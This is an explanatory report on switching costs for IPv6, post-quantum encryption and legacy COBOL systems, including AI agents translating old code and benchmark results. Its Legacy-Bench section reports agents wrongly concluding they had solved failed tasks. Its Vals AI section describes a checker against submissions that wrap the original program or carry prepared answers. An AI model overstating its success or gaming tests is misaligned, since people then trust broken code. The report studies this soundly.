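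Most networks have instead made each IPv4 address serve more devices. With network address translation, or NAT, all the devices in a home share one public address. If two laptops request the same web page, the router replaces each laptop's private address with the public one and gives each connection its own number, such as 40001 and 40002. It then uses these numbers to deliver each reply to the right laptop. There are 65,536 possible numbers, so one address can support many connections. Internet providers can do the same with larger equipment so that many households share an address. The main drawback is that an outside machine cannot easily start a connection to a device behind the router.

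Organisations can also sell their spare IPv4 addresses, so a growing network can buy more without waiting for others to adopt IPv6. Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services* links the growth of IPv6 to lower pressure on this market. Networks that move to IPv6 therefore make it cheaper for others to stay with IPv4.

Networks have little financial reason to adopt IPv6 early. Suppose a hundred networks all use IPv4, and running IPv6 alongside it would cost each of them $10,000 a year. A network that runs both saves $200 a year on address-sharing equipment for every other network that also runs IPv6, so the first to adopt it would spend $10,000 a year and save nothing until others followed.

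| Other networks already on IPv6 | Yearly saving | Yearly gain or loss from joining them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | –$10,000 |
| 10 | $2,000 | –$8,000 |
| 50 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 99 | $19,800 | +$9,800 |

All hundred networks would gain by moving to IPv6 together, but the first fifty to move would lose money until others followed. A network that dropped IPv4 would do even worse, because it could no longer reach the networks that stayed. If better NAT equipment halved the saving to $100 a year for each other network that had moved, each network would save only $9,900 a year even if everyone moved. Each would still be $100 a year worse off, at least until they could all switch IPv4 off. Cheap address sharing through NAT can therefore remove the reason to move as well as delay the move.

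Real networks differ more than those in the example. APNIC explains that established providers had invested heavily in IPv4 and wanted a return on it, while newer ones often found IPv6 cheaper overall. Reliance Jio, an Indian mobile operator, built a very large IPv6 network. Newcomers also benefit because a few companies carry much of the internet's traffic. Once Google and Meta offer IPv6, a new operator can send a large share of its customers' traffic over IPv6 from the first day, without persuading thousands of smaller sites to adopt it.

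### How far IPv6 has spread

Ford reports in *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* that Google's figure for IPv6 use first passed 50% on 28 March 2026. Other measurements are lower, and Bush objects in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (2026) that Google's number mostly reflects people watching YouTube.

| Measurement in spring 2026 | IPv6 share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Users who reach Google's services over IPv6 | 50.1% | Ford |
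| Users whose devices are able to use IPv6, with each country weighted by its number of internet users | 42% | APNIC |
| Average of figures from APNIC, Cloudflare, Facebook and Google | 43% | Ford |
| Traffic through the Seattle Internet Exchange, where networks connect to one another | About 10% | Bush |

APNIC runs its test inside online advertisements. Google's advertising system shows more of these ads in some countries than in others on any given day, so APNIC weights the results. APNIC suggests treating its own figure and Google's as the two ends of a likely range. The Seattle figure probably understates how much people use IPv6. Jordi Palet, commenting on APNIC's article, points out that large content companies keep copies of popular videos inside internet providers' networks. A video may then cross an exchange once and reach thousands of viewers over IPv6.

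Palet also guesses that Google's share would be 65% to 75% if it included China. That is hard to reconcile with APNIC's figure, which gives weight to China's large online population but is lower than Google's.

IPv6 adoption varies widely between countries. Ford gives 73% for France and 72% for India, but 17% for Italy, 10% for Spain and 4% for Egypt. Growth is also slow. Google's figure reached 49.56% in June 2025 but took another nine months to pass 50%. Another reader of APNIC's article estimates that both main measurements have risen by about ten percentage points every three years since 2018. At that pace, IPv6 would reach everyone in the early 2040s.

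APNIC argues that this slow pace is not a failure, because each provider had to weigh the cost for itself. That is a fair defence of the providers, and it also explains why nobody could have repeated the 1983 switch, since no agency controls every network's equipment. But APNIC also points out that IPv4 with several layers of address sharing is complicated to run, so keeping it costs money too.

### Encryption that becomes unsafe

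IPv4 is inconvenient, but it works as well as it ever did. An encryption standard, however, can suddenly lose its value if someone finds a way to break it, and anyone who keeps using it is worse off even if nobody else has switched.

Many secure connections rely on RSA or elliptic curves, two kinds of encryption built on mathematical problems that are very hard for ordinary computers but that a large quantum computer could solve. Post-quantum cryptography uses other problems, which researchers believe are hard for both kinds of computer. The change is urgent even before a large quantum computer exists, because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. This matters most for key establishment, the step in which two machines agree on a secret key. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or published a program, can wait a little longer because attackers cannot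 use a quantum computer to forge them until one exists.

The official US timetable follows this sequence and comes mainly from the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June. The first date below belongs to a separate programme for national security systems, which Otto (2026) describes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

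| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms |
| 31 December 2027 | NIST, the US standards agency, finishes a trial migration of some of its own systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Federal agencies' most important systems use post-quantum key establishment |
| 31 December 2031 | The same systems use post-quantum signatures |

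The 2030 and 2031 deadlines apply only to systems that agencies class as high-value or high-impact, and they exclude national security systems. The order also directs regulators to propose a rule that would set an end-of-2030 deadline for government contractors. It has no force abroad and only directs the State Department to encourage other governments and industries to follow. Otto adds that the earlier federal target was 2035 and that Google aims to finish its migration in 2029.

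Progress depends a lot on who controls the machines. Apple could add post-quantum protection to iMessage in 2024 because it supplies the software at both ends. Web connections are also fairly easy to upgrade, because the browser and the website choose an encryption method that both support. A website can therefore add a post-quantum method without shutting out people with older browsers, and it gains some protection as soon as any visitor's browser supports the new method. This makes early adoption more useful than it is with IPv6. But connections that use the old method remain exposed, so the website eventually has to stop accepting it and lose the remaining visitors whose browsers support nothing newer.

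Large organisations often have to find their encryption before they can replace it. In June 2026 the budget office told US agencies to migrate in phases and submit plans (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*). In December the National Security Agency (NSA) was still advising owners of sensitive systems to inventory their algorithms and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update. Many evidently do not know how much they have to replace. The executive order calls for guidance on a standard list of the cryptography in each product, which software could check automatically. It also directs NIST to speed up its testing of cryptographic products, which suggests that verification is also slowing the migration.

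Old encryption can stay in use for many years after it is officially retired. NIST told federal agencies to stop signing with 1024-bit RSA keys after 2013, but some older systems still depend on them. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures and factor these keys with fewer resources. RSA keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

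On 2 December, the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography after AI companies privately told the government about discoveries that affect encryption now in use. Eight companies, including Apple, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, then called for everyone to move as soon as possible (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Tsai quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who infers that common elliptic curves are much weaker than people thought, but the companies have not published the details. US agencies see no immediate and widespread threat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, likewise considers it wrong to say that anyone has "cracked" current encryption.

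AI has therefore given people a new reason to leave an old standard. In the switching condition, it raises the gain from moving and lowers some of the costs. But it can also weaken the replacements. Otto reports that Anthropic published a method that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two main post-quantum standards, although it does not break them in practice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a candidate for a later signature standard. Organisations may have to change encryption more than once, so it makes sense to build systems whose encryption is easy to replace.

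### What AI agents could change

AI agents can write and test network software, which would have helped a lot in 1982. An agent could have sent Natalie's system every kind of routine message before anyone connected it to the network, and would probably have found the bug that made it crash. Agents could also configure dual-stack networks and search old programs for outdated encryption.

In the example of the hundred networks, suppose agents cut the yearly cost of running IPv6 from $10,000 to $4,000. A network would then break even once 20 others had moved, instead of 50. The first to move would still lose $4,000 a year. Agents could also make address sharing cheaper to manage, which would reduce the savings from IPv6 and push the break-even point back up, so the net effect on IPv6 adoption is unclear.

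Agents acting for the owners could do more about the remaining problem by making contingent contracts cheap enough for millions of owners to use. Each network's agent might promise to adopt IPv6 if at least 60 others did so by the same date. At the original prices, every owner could safely sign, because adoption by 60 other networks would save it $12,000 a year for a cost of $10,000. Once all hundred had signed, they would all switch and each would gain $9,800. The agents could also test each other's connections beforehand and agree on when to return to the old protocol if something failed.

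This prediction is based on the costs and has little direct evidence so far. It would also fail with the better NAT equipment in the example, because network owners would then not benefit from any agreement to adopt IPv6 at its original cost. Owners of spare IPv4 addresses may prefer the shortage to continue, because it keeps up the price of their addresses. An agent also can't keep a promise about a live network unless the owner trusts the agent with that network. A hospital might reasonably let an agent prepare the change but insist that its own staff choose the night to make it.

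Delegation can make coordination easier even without negotiation, because fewer people have to decide. APNIC notes that companies such as Cloudflare already offer websites over both protocols even when the site's own servers use only one. If millions of owners relied on agents from a few suppliers, a change in those agents' default settings could move many networks at once, much as Malis's setting did in 1983. Protocols made for agents generally run over the same internet, so their users would benefit too. But everyone would also share the same mistakes. The bug that Natalie describes crashed one computer, but it could take down thousands if a popular agent had installed the faulty software everywhere.

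Some systems would keep their old encryption whatever the agents agreed. Tsai's page includes a report that four bitcoin wallets, untouched since the currency's first year, moved 50 bitcoins each to newer and more secure address formats within hours of the NSA's warning. Such a transfer requires the wallet's keys, so an agent cannot make it for an owner who has died or lost them. Similarly, an agent can tell a factory that its old controllers use unsafe encryption, but if the manufacturer no longer supplies updates, the factory has to buy new controllers.

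## Why COBOL and mainframes have lasted

Unlike a network changing its protocol, a bank can replace the program that keeps its accounts without waiting for others to change too. Yet many banks and government agencies still run COBOL programs from the 1960s and 1970s on mainframes. Most of the figures often cited for how much of the world's business depends on COBOL are unreliable, and the records of particular systems are better evidence for why these programs have lasted.

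### What COBOL and mainframes do well

COBOL stands for Common Business-Oriented Language. Its designers wanted programs to read like English, so a programmer can write "MULTIPLY PRICE BY QUANTITY GIVING TOTAL" where most languages use symbols.

COBOL's best-known strength is exact decimal arithmetic. Most languages store fractions in binary by default, and binary cannot represent one tenth exactly, just as decimal cannot represent one third. If a program using binary fractions multiplies a charge of $1.005 by 100 to convert it to cents, it gets 100.49999999999999, which rounds to 100 cents instead of 101. A COBOL programmer declares how many digits a number has on each side of the decimal point, and the computer stores exactly those digits.

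IBM, which makes most of the world's mainframes, says this feature helped win over large financial institutions. Cobsolete, a blog critical of COBOL, objects that any general-purpose language can do the same calculations. That is true, but Java programmers, for example, have to remember to use a decimal library. If someone translating COBOL forgets, the new program will occasionally be wrong by a cent.

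A mainframe is a large central computer that handles transactions for many users at once and has duplicate parts in case one fails. Much of its work is batch processing, in which it collects transactions and processes them together, often overnight. A bank might save the day's payments in a file, sort them by account number and then update every account in order. This suited magnetic tape, which a computer had to read from one end to the other, and it is still efficient when most accounts need updating. Cash machines need an answer within seconds, so mainframes also run software, such as IBM's CICS, that handles requests as they arrive.

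IBM says one of its systems can process 25 billion encrypted transactions a day, or about 290,000 a second. IBM sells these systems, but a large customer, the US tax agency, also reports good results. The Treasury Department's *Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*, published in 2026, puts the availability of the agency's computers at between 99.99% and 99.999%, which allows between 53 and 5 minutes of downtime a year. The figure covers newer machines as well as mainframes.

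### Where the popular figures come from

Estimates of the COBOL still in use range from about 200 billion lines to more than 800 billion. Planet Mainframe's *COBOL, the incessant number cruncher* attributes a 1990s figure of 220 billion to the research firm Gartner. Cobsolete argues that Gartner never counted COBOL. In 1995 the firm forecast that fixing the Year 2000 bug would cost $300 billion, at a dollar a line. Others took this to mean the world had 300 billion lines of code, and assumed 50% to 60% of them were COBOL. An anonymous contributor to Slashdot's *Are We Overestimating the Number of COBOL Transactions Each Day?* (2021) traces the 200 billion lines to a 1997 survey by Datapro, a company that Gartner bought that year. Whichever account is right, the lower estimate is about 30 years old.

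The Open Mainframe Project, an industry group, published a newer estimate of 250 billion lines of COBOL in 2021. According to TechChannel's *COBOL Survey Results Prove Pervasiveness, Value and a Bright Future*, the group invited its members' contacts, mainframe user groups and a Facebook group for COBOL programmers to answer a questionnaire, then extrapolated from several hundred replies.

The figure of 800 billion lines comes from a survey for Micro Focus, a company that sold COBOL tools. Vanson Bourne, the agency that ran the survey, states in *Size of COBOL* (2022) that Micro Focus saw a chance to "own" the COBOL space by updating the old number. The agency questioned 1,104 people. *How much COBOL is really out there?* (Mortimer and Airey, 2024) reports that these people estimated how much COBOL their organisations had, and that the agency adjusted their answers for uncertainty. The agency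 then weighted the results using Micro Focus's own estimates of market size, which gave a range of 775 to 850 billion lines.

The two surveys could easily differ this much because a few very large organisations have most of the code. In the Open Mainframe Project's survey, over 15% of financial organisations had less than a million lines each, while slightly more than 7% had over a billion. Among 100 such organisations, the seven largest would have at least 7 billion lines between them, and the 15 smallest less than 15 million. A worldwide estimate therefore depends mainly on how many very large organisations the researchers assume there are. The US Social Security Administration has 60 million lines, according to TechChannel, and it would take more than 13,000 organisations of that size to reach 800 billion.

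The claim that COBOL handles 95% of cash-machine transactions probably comes from Datapro's 1997 survey too. Cobsolete and the Slashdot contributor, whose accounts may not be independent, both report that only 421 mainframe users took part. They infer that the 95% was the share of mainframe owners in the card business who used their mainframes for card transactions, which would be much less surprising. Cobsolete's own estimate, that COBOL handles at most 40% of card payments, is no better because it treats all banks as the same size.

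Later writers give other sources for the 95% figure. Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* attributes it to companies that keep COBOL systems working. Polizeros (2017) quotes an article that credits Reuters with both the 95% and an estimate that COBOL systems handle $3 trillion a day. The Reuters report reprinted as Firstpost's *Banks scramble to fix old systems as IT 'cowboys' ride into sunset* (2017) includes the $3 trillion but not the 95%, which Reuters may have published elsewhere. IBM also repeats the 95% but gives the daily sum as more than $3 billion rather than $3 trillion.

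The figure for banks has a similar history. Skinner (2024), in *Anyone want to hire an old man who knows COBOL?*, recalls writing seven years earlier that 43% of the global financial system ran on COBOL. By 2024, PC Magazine was citing a 2022 journal paper for the same percentage, but as a share of all banking systems. IBM gives "more than 40%" of online banking systems. The percentage has hardly changed even though it has been applied to different things, which suggests that people have been copying it without measuring it again.

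COBOL is still common in banking. Michael Abbott, who leads banking at the consulting firm Accenture, told Fortune (2023) that the vast majority of major banks have it in their core systems. Accenture earns money from replacing such systems, but it also sees many of them firsthand.

### What government audits show

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies to name the three legacy systems they most needed to modernise. It scored the resulting 69 systems on 16 attributes such as age, security and operating cost. *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) lists the eleven most in need of replacement.

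| Department or agency | Age in years | Outdated programming language | Planned completion of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 60 | Yes | No plan |
| Treasury | 59 | Yes | Dates for part of the work |
| Health and Human Services | 55 | Yes | Dates for part of the work |
| Treasury | 51 | Yes | Dates for part of the work |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | No | December 2028 |
| Agriculture | 41 | Yes | 2031 |
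| Transportation | 31 | Yes | 2030 |
| Commerce | 30 | No | Dates for part of the work |
| Homeland Security | 30 | No | September 2026 |
| Energy | 25 | Yes | No plan |
| Interior | 23 | Yes | August 2027 |

Seven of the eleven had known security weaknesses, and four depended on hardware or software that its makers no longer supported. These were the worst of the systems that agencies had put forward, so they are not typical. But agencies have been slow to replace the systems that GAO singled out earlier. In 2019 it named ten, which cost about $337 million a year to run, according to GAO's *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems* (2023). By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three, and four of the others appear again in the 2025 list.

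The government spends over $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80% of it on running and maintaining existing systems. Replacing old systems does not necessarily save much of that money. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) reports that the federal fund of that name had invested about $1.03 billion in 68 modernisation projects by June 2025. Eleven projects had saved a total of $13.5 million. Twenty-four were expected to save a total of $1.06 billion, while some were not expected to save anything.

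One of the Treasury systems shows how uncertain the calculation can be. GAO withholds the names, but the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* identifies the 59-year-old system as the Business Master File. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, uses it for business taxpayers' accounts, and it costs $332 million a year to run. The IRS estimated in 2024 that modernising it would cost $549 million, but an independent assessment put the figure at $1.25 billion. Over ten years at 5% interest, a new system would have to cut running costs by 21% to repay the lower sum and by 49% to repay the higher one. A manager could reasonably approve the project on the lower estimate and reject it on the higher one.

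### The Individual Master File

The IRS keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, a system from the 1960s written in COBOL and assembly language, which is specific to one type of processor. Nearly all of the agency's other applications depend on the file's output, directly or indirectly.

The IRS abandoned its first attempt at a replacement in 2009, according to the National Taxpayers Union, and began another the same year. GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025) describes what followed. A milestone for replacing some of the system's functions slipped from 2014 to 2023. In 2021 the IRS planned to replace the whole system by 2030, and later brought the date forward to fiscal year 2028. It had spent $2 billion by September 2024. In March 2025 it paused all its modernisation programmes to reconsider its priorities.

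The project had problems besides a lack of money. In fiscal year 2024 it spent $267 million of its $338 million budget, partly because of contract changes and unused labour. The following year the agency lost 31% of its IT staff, MeriTalk reports.

Much of the new code already existed by then. Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024) describes how the IRS converted the system's core code to Java and ran it in parallel with the old version to check that the results matched. Before that, it had to standardise the data, because only some records had dashes in Social Security numbers.

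Testing the new version by running it alongside the old one takes a lot of work. The IRS has about 163 million taxpayers, so if the two versions disagreed about one in 10,000, staff would have 16,300 accounts to examine. A mismatch could come from a mistake in the new code, an old mistake that the new code had corrected, or a rule that nobody had written down. Congress also keeps changing the tax law, so programmers may have to make the same changes to both versions.

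The new processing engine finally went into regular use in mid-2025. According to the Treasury Department's plan, programmers have also converted several earlier stages of processing to Java and will continue with others in 2026 and 2027. The plan's section on tax accounts gives no date for retiring the Individual Master File.

### Two banks that changed systems

Commonwealth Bank of Australia replaced its core banking system, the software that keeps customers' accounts, with help from Accenture and the software company SAP. Reuters reports that the project took five years and cost more than A$1 billion, then about US$750 million. SAP sells banking software, so the bank did not have to write a whole new system. A bank that buys software still has to adapt it, move accounts to it, connect it to other systems, test everything and train staff. Reuters does not break down the cost by task, but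 cheaper code would probably have saved only part of it.

Keeping an old system can look cheaper than replacing it. Reuters found that experienced COBOL programmers could earn more than $100 an hour. At that rate, a programmer working 2,000 hours a year costs $200,000, and US$750 million would pay for 100 of them for more than 37 years. The bank would also have to pay for its mainframes, and its old system might prevent it from offering new services, but it could pay for many expensive repairs before replacement became cheaper.

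The changeover can also go wrong. Over a single weekend in April 2018, TSB, a British bank, moved the accounts of its roughly five million customers from systems run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. The software was finished and the data arrived intact, but TSB had not made sure that the platform would cope with all its customers. The platform immediately began to fail, and many customers could not use their accounts. TSB did not return to normal until December, and in 2022 British regulators fined it £48.65 million for failures in risk management and governance.

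### Why replacement costs so much

The obstacles in these projects affect different parts of the switching cost.

| Obstacle | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Undocumented rules | Programmers of old bank systems rarely wrote handbooks | Rewriting and verification |
| Inconsistent data | The IRS had Social Security numbers with and without dashes | Rewriting and verification |
| Connected systems | Hundreds of IRS applications use the Individual Master File | Coordination |
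| Regulation | The IRS must apply new tax laws while it replaces the system | Rewriting and verification |
| Risk of failure | TSB's customers could not use their accounts | Verification |
| Users' habits | Over 60,000 IRS employees use one old case-handling system every day | Retraining |

Even though each organisation owns its software, replacing part of it takes coordination. The team replacing a master file has to keep supplying hundreds of other applications with data they can read, or get the people responsible for those applications to change them. An adapter can keep supplying the old format, but then the organisation has to maintain the adapter.

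Undocumented rules are expensive because a program's behaviour may be the only record of what it is supposed to do. Jay Moseley, a retired COBOL programmer, told DW that you can pick up 40-year-old COBOL and work out more or less what its author was doing and why. But a former COBOL programmer wrote on Slashdot that it can be very hard to find out why a statement is there when everyone who knew has died. Both could be right, since a line that subtracts a fee may be readable without showing which customers agreed to pay it or whether the fee is still legal.

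The retirement of COBOL programmers makes this worse, and concern about it dates back to at least 2012. Skinner (2017) cites a Computerworld survey from that year in which 46% of IT professionals saw a growing shortage of COBOL programmers, and half put the average age of their COBOL staff at 45 or more. In 2013, Bill Hinshaw postponed retirement and founded COBOL Cowboys, a company that finds work for veterans like himself. Reuters also spoke to a programmer whose bank laid him off in 2012 and hired him back as a contractor two years later to fix problems its managers had not expected.

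New programmers can learn COBOL. IBM told Reuters that it had trained more than 180,000 developers in 12 years, and the Open Mainframe Project's survey found that some employers train their own. But a course cannot teach them the history of a particular bank's software. At the IRS, part of the Treasury Department, new staff are increasingly unfamiliar with both the old languages and the way the old systems organise data, and the employees who do know them are eligible to retire. This shortage of knowledge gives the agency a reason to replace its systems, but as those employees retire, it also loses the people who could best check the replacement.

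### Whether the old systems are good enough

Some old systems may survive because they work well and a replacement would bring little benefit. One Slashdot commenter asked a friend at an insurance company why it still ran old COBOL code, and the friend answered, "All the bugs are known." That is a sensible reason to keep a program, because a new version might have fewer bugs but the staff would not yet know where they were.

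If this were the main explanation, owners would make little effort to leave their old systems. But the IRS has been trying to replace the Individual Master File for well over a decade. Its employees may have to log in to several systems to solve one taxpayer's problem, and Koskinen found it very difficult to combine these systems without changing the master file.

Many companies seem content to wait. In each industry the Open Mainframe Project surveyed, 59% to 80% of respondents said their organisations were retiring three or fewer COBOL applications. In the Micro Focus survey, 64% intended to modernise their COBOL applications rather than replace them. But these surveys reached people who still work with COBOL. As Cobsolete points out about earlier mainframe surveys, dissatisfied users leave and so drop out of the sample.

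A system can be good enough for one purpose but not for another. High availability keeps the IRS's computers running, but it doesn't make the tax rules inside them easy to change. A program can calculate every account correctly for decades and become a problem only when a new law or online service requires something its designers did not plan for. Many of the ordinary COBOL programs that auditors and journalists never hear about have probably lasted because they are good enough. Switching costs better explain why the systems on GAO's list are still running, because their owners have already identified them as needing replacement.

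Neglect may be a third reason. Eight of the eleven systems on that list had no complete modernisation plan, and two had no plan at all. In April 2026, members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would make agencies list all their legacy systems and draw up five-year plans for them. CGI (2026), an IT contractor that could benefit from the work, supports reform. The plans would help Congress see which delays come from real difficulties, but they would not make the systems easier to test.

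### The mainframe in 2026

Old COBOL programs can run on new mainframes. IBM released the z17 generation in 2025. The IRS uses IBM and Unisys mainframes and recently upgraded their tape storage and operating systems. It also plans to use AI to manage their workloads.

IBM now argues that customers' real difficulty is with the systems around their COBOL programs, not with COBOL itself. A mainframe program may depend on CICS to handle requests, Db2 to store data and RACF to control access, all of which work closely with the hardware. Translating the program into Java does not replace any of them. IBM therefore offers tools for gradual modernisation, including watsonx Code Assistant for Z, which uses AI to explain COBOL programs and convert selected parts to Java. The Java code can then run on the same mainframe beside the remaining COBOL.

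This argument suits IBM because its customers can leave COBOL and still buy its mainframes. Its competitors have the opposite interest. Antony Jenkins, a former head of Barclays, called replacing old bank systems "immensely complex" in the Reuters report, but his company sells new ones. Micro Focus had reason to emphasise how much COBOL there was and how sensible it would be to modernise it with the company's help.

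The IRS had Java code running in tests by 2024 but still depends on the old system, which supports part of IBM's case. However, in 2024 the agency intended to move the Individual Master File to the cloud once the new version had run successfully for some time, so its experience does not show that the mainframe has to stay. Java runs on many kinds of computer, so customers who gradually convert their programs to it on IBM's mainframes may find it easier to leave later, if the new code does not rely on the same IBM software as the old.

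## AI translation of COBOL and other old code

On 23 February 2026 the AI company Anthropic argued in *COBOL modernization with AI* that the main obstacle to replacing COBOL systems had been the cost of understanding them. Companies, it said, had to pay large teams of consultants for years to trace how their programs worked, which cost more than rewriting the code. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, can do much of this work and cut projects from years to quarters.

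IBM's shares fell 13% that day. Rosenbaum, in *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?*, puts the loss in market value at $40 billion. More than two years earlier, Weiss (2023), in *Can AI fix Wall Street’s ‘spaghetti code’ crisis?*, had reported that IBM and Microsoft were already betting on AI to deal with old COBOL. Investors presumably feared that customers could now leave IBM's mainframes with a competitor's help, but their reaction is not evidence that any customer had done so.

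IBM replied the same day. Thomas (2026) wrote in *Lost in Translation* that translating code differs from modernising a platform. IBM makes this argument about the databases and transaction software around a COBOL program.

Anthropic and IBM could both be right. Undocumented rules make old code more expensive to verify as well as to rewrite, so agents that make the code easier to understand reduce both costs. But even a bank that understands its programs perfectly still has to test the replacement, move the data and connect the other systems that depend on it.

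### The steps of a migration

Suppose a bank wants to move a program that charges overdraft fees every night from COBOL to Java. The bank first needs a map of what the program depends on and what depends on it. GitHub describes a system in which one agent reads the COBOL files, another traces the calls between programs, and a third draws a diagram. Anthropic points out that some dependencies never appear as calls. The fee program might write a file that a tax-reporting program reads six hours later, even though neither program's code refers to the other.

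The bank then has to recover the rules in the code. An agent may find that the program charges no fee on accounts whose numbers begin with 7, but the code may not explain why. The reason might be a promise to customers of a smaller bank that this one bought in 1988, and someone at the bank would have to find out whether the promise still holds. *Learnings from COBOL modernization in the real world*, an article reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub from a vendor with more than 400 enterprise customers, argues that this reverse engineering decides whether a mainframe project succeeds, and that AI needs context that isn't in the source code.

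Next, the agent writes the Java version. Anthropic recommends translating one component at a time and putting adapters around the remaining COBOL, so that a mistake affects only a small part of the system.

The team then gives both versions the same inputs and compares the outputs. Preparing this comparison early helps. When converting a client's Fortran program to C++, Mistral AI built its comparison tools before letting agents translate anything. The tools checked the final results and intermediate values that the client's reservoir engineers had chosen. Checking intermediate values makes it easier to locate an error.

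In the system that GitHub describes, one agent extracts the business rules, a second writes tests for them, and a third writes code that passes the tests. This is efficient but risky unless the tests also use real output from the old program. If the first agent misses the rule that exempts accounts beginning with 7 from a charge, the second will write a test that requires the charge, and the third will write code that applies it.

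Software can also review the translation. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) describes a system that combines analytic checkers with a language model acting as a judge, which reduces the amount of code people have to read. Such a judge can find suspicious passages, but it may misread a rule in the same way the translating model did.

Once the tests pass, the bank runs the old and new programs on real accounts for weeks or months and uses only the old program's results. This catches cases that nobody thought to test, such as an account that closes on the last day of the month, but it misses any case that doesn't arise during the run. If the new program miscalculates interest on 29 February, a run in 2027 will not reveal it, because 2027 is not a leap year.

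Finally, the bank switches to the new version and keeps the old one ready in case of trouble. TSB's platform failed at this stage even though its software was finished.

An overnight fee program is well suited to migration by an agent because, like other batch jobs, it has inputs and correct outputs that are known in advance. The agent can keep revising its code until the results match. Cognition (2026), a company that makes coding agents, estimates that such jobs account for 30% to 50% of COBOL migrations. A program that answers cash machines is harder to migrate because its answers depend on a database that other programs are changing at the same time. In April 2026 Cognition judged that agents could not migrate such programs on their own, but could help people read them.

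### A decimal calculation that goes wrong

COBOL's exact decimal arithmetic is a common source of errors in translation. If a COBOL program multiplies a price of $4.35 by 100 units and stores the total in a field with two decimal places, it gets exactly $435.00. When a result has more decimal places than the field, COBOL cuts off the extra digits unless the programmer specifies rounding.

A naive Java translation would use the type "double", which stores fractions in binary. The closest double to 4.35 is about 4.3499999999999996, and multiplying that by 100 gives 434.99999999999994. If the Java program then cuts off the digits after the cents, as the COBOL program did, the total becomes $434.99.

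Rounding would correct this total but make others wrong. For example, a 1.5% fee on $4.50 is $0.0675. The COBOL program truncates this to 6 cents, while a Java program that rounds would charge 7 cents.

| Version | 100 × $4.35 | 1.5% of $4.50 |
|---|---|---|
| COBOL, cutting off extra digits | $435.00 | $0.06 |
| Java double, cutting off extra digits | $434.99 | $0.06 |
| Java double, rounding | $435.00 | $0.07 |
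| Java BigDecimal, cutting off extra digits | $435.00 | $0.06 |

BigDecimal, Java's exact decimal type, gives the right answer in both cases, but only if the programmer creates the number from the text "4.35". Creating it from the double 4.35 copies the binary error into the BigDecimal, and the total is $434.99 again.

Each of the two faulty versions would pass a test suite that contained only the calculation it gets right. The target language can also matter. A developer's post on HackerNoon describes a translation tool that uses exact decimals when it produces Java, C# or Python, but binary fractions when it produces Go. This trap is famous, and a good agent will usually avoid it, but old business programs contain many less familiar ones.

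### Errors that nobody notices

In *Legacy-Bench*, Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes (2026) tested agents on hundreds of tasks in old programming languages, nearly half of them in COBOL. The agents had to fix bugs, add features or translate programs, and pass tests they could not see. The twelve combinations of model and agent software solved between 16.9% and 42.5% of the tasks. The same models scored above 70% on popular tests of modern programming.

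In 97% of the failures, the agent concluded that it had solved the task. One agent's payroll program deducted $275 for health insurance instead of $125, which made the later totals wrong, but it passed 24 of its 29 tests. A faulty Java program often crashes and reports the line that caused the problem, so an agent can try again, whereas a faulty COBOL program is more likely to finish normally and print a believable number. Of the 44 tasks that no model solved, 31 were in COBOL.

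Tchourakov and his colleagues work for Factory, which sells Droid, the coding agent that achieved the highest score. Factory's full list of scores suggests that this conflict of interest didn't distort the main result. With the same model, Droid beat the model maker's own agent by only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points, whereas switching models within Droid changed its score by more than 25 points.

These results date from April 2026 and are already old. The finding about silent errors will probably stay true for longer than the scores, because it comes from how COBOL programs fail. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the bank still can't assume that the remaining ones will be visible when the program runs.

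Size is a further difficulty. *RepoMod-Bench* (February 2026) tested four agent configurations on translating whole projects. On average, they passed 91.3% of the tests for projects of under 10,000 lines, but only 15.3% for projects of over 50,000. The US Social Security Administration has 60 million lines of COBOL, 1,200 times the size of a 50,000-line project. Its programmers could divide the work into small pieces, but they would then have to make sure the pieces worked together.

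### The scores in October 2026

*Code Migration* (2026), by Vals AI, which tests AI models, contains one of the most detailed comparisons of current models. The models had to translate each of 30 open-source command-line programs from its original language (Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust or C++) into the other four, which made 120 migrations. They also had to translate ten COBOL programs into Java. Some of the COBOL programs were real open-source programs, and Vals AI built others to imitate business systems, with batch jobs, terminal screens and stored records.

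The model worked offline with the original program and submitted its translation. Vals AI then ran the translation through tests the model had never seen, roughly 100 to 400 for each command-line migration. A separate checker scored any submission zero if it merely wrapped the original program, contained prepared answers or was in the wrong language.

The overall score is the average share of hidden tests passed, with each of the 40 original programs counting equally. Vals AI does not list the COBOL scores separately, but they can be calculated from the overall and command-line scores because command-line programs make up three quarters of the total. The results below are from 29 October 2026, and the COBOL scores are accurate to about 0.2 points.

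| Model | Overall | Command-line programs | COBOL to Java, calculated | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.83% | 69.8% | 69.9% | $46.40 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.17% | 67.6% | 69.9% | $57.82 |
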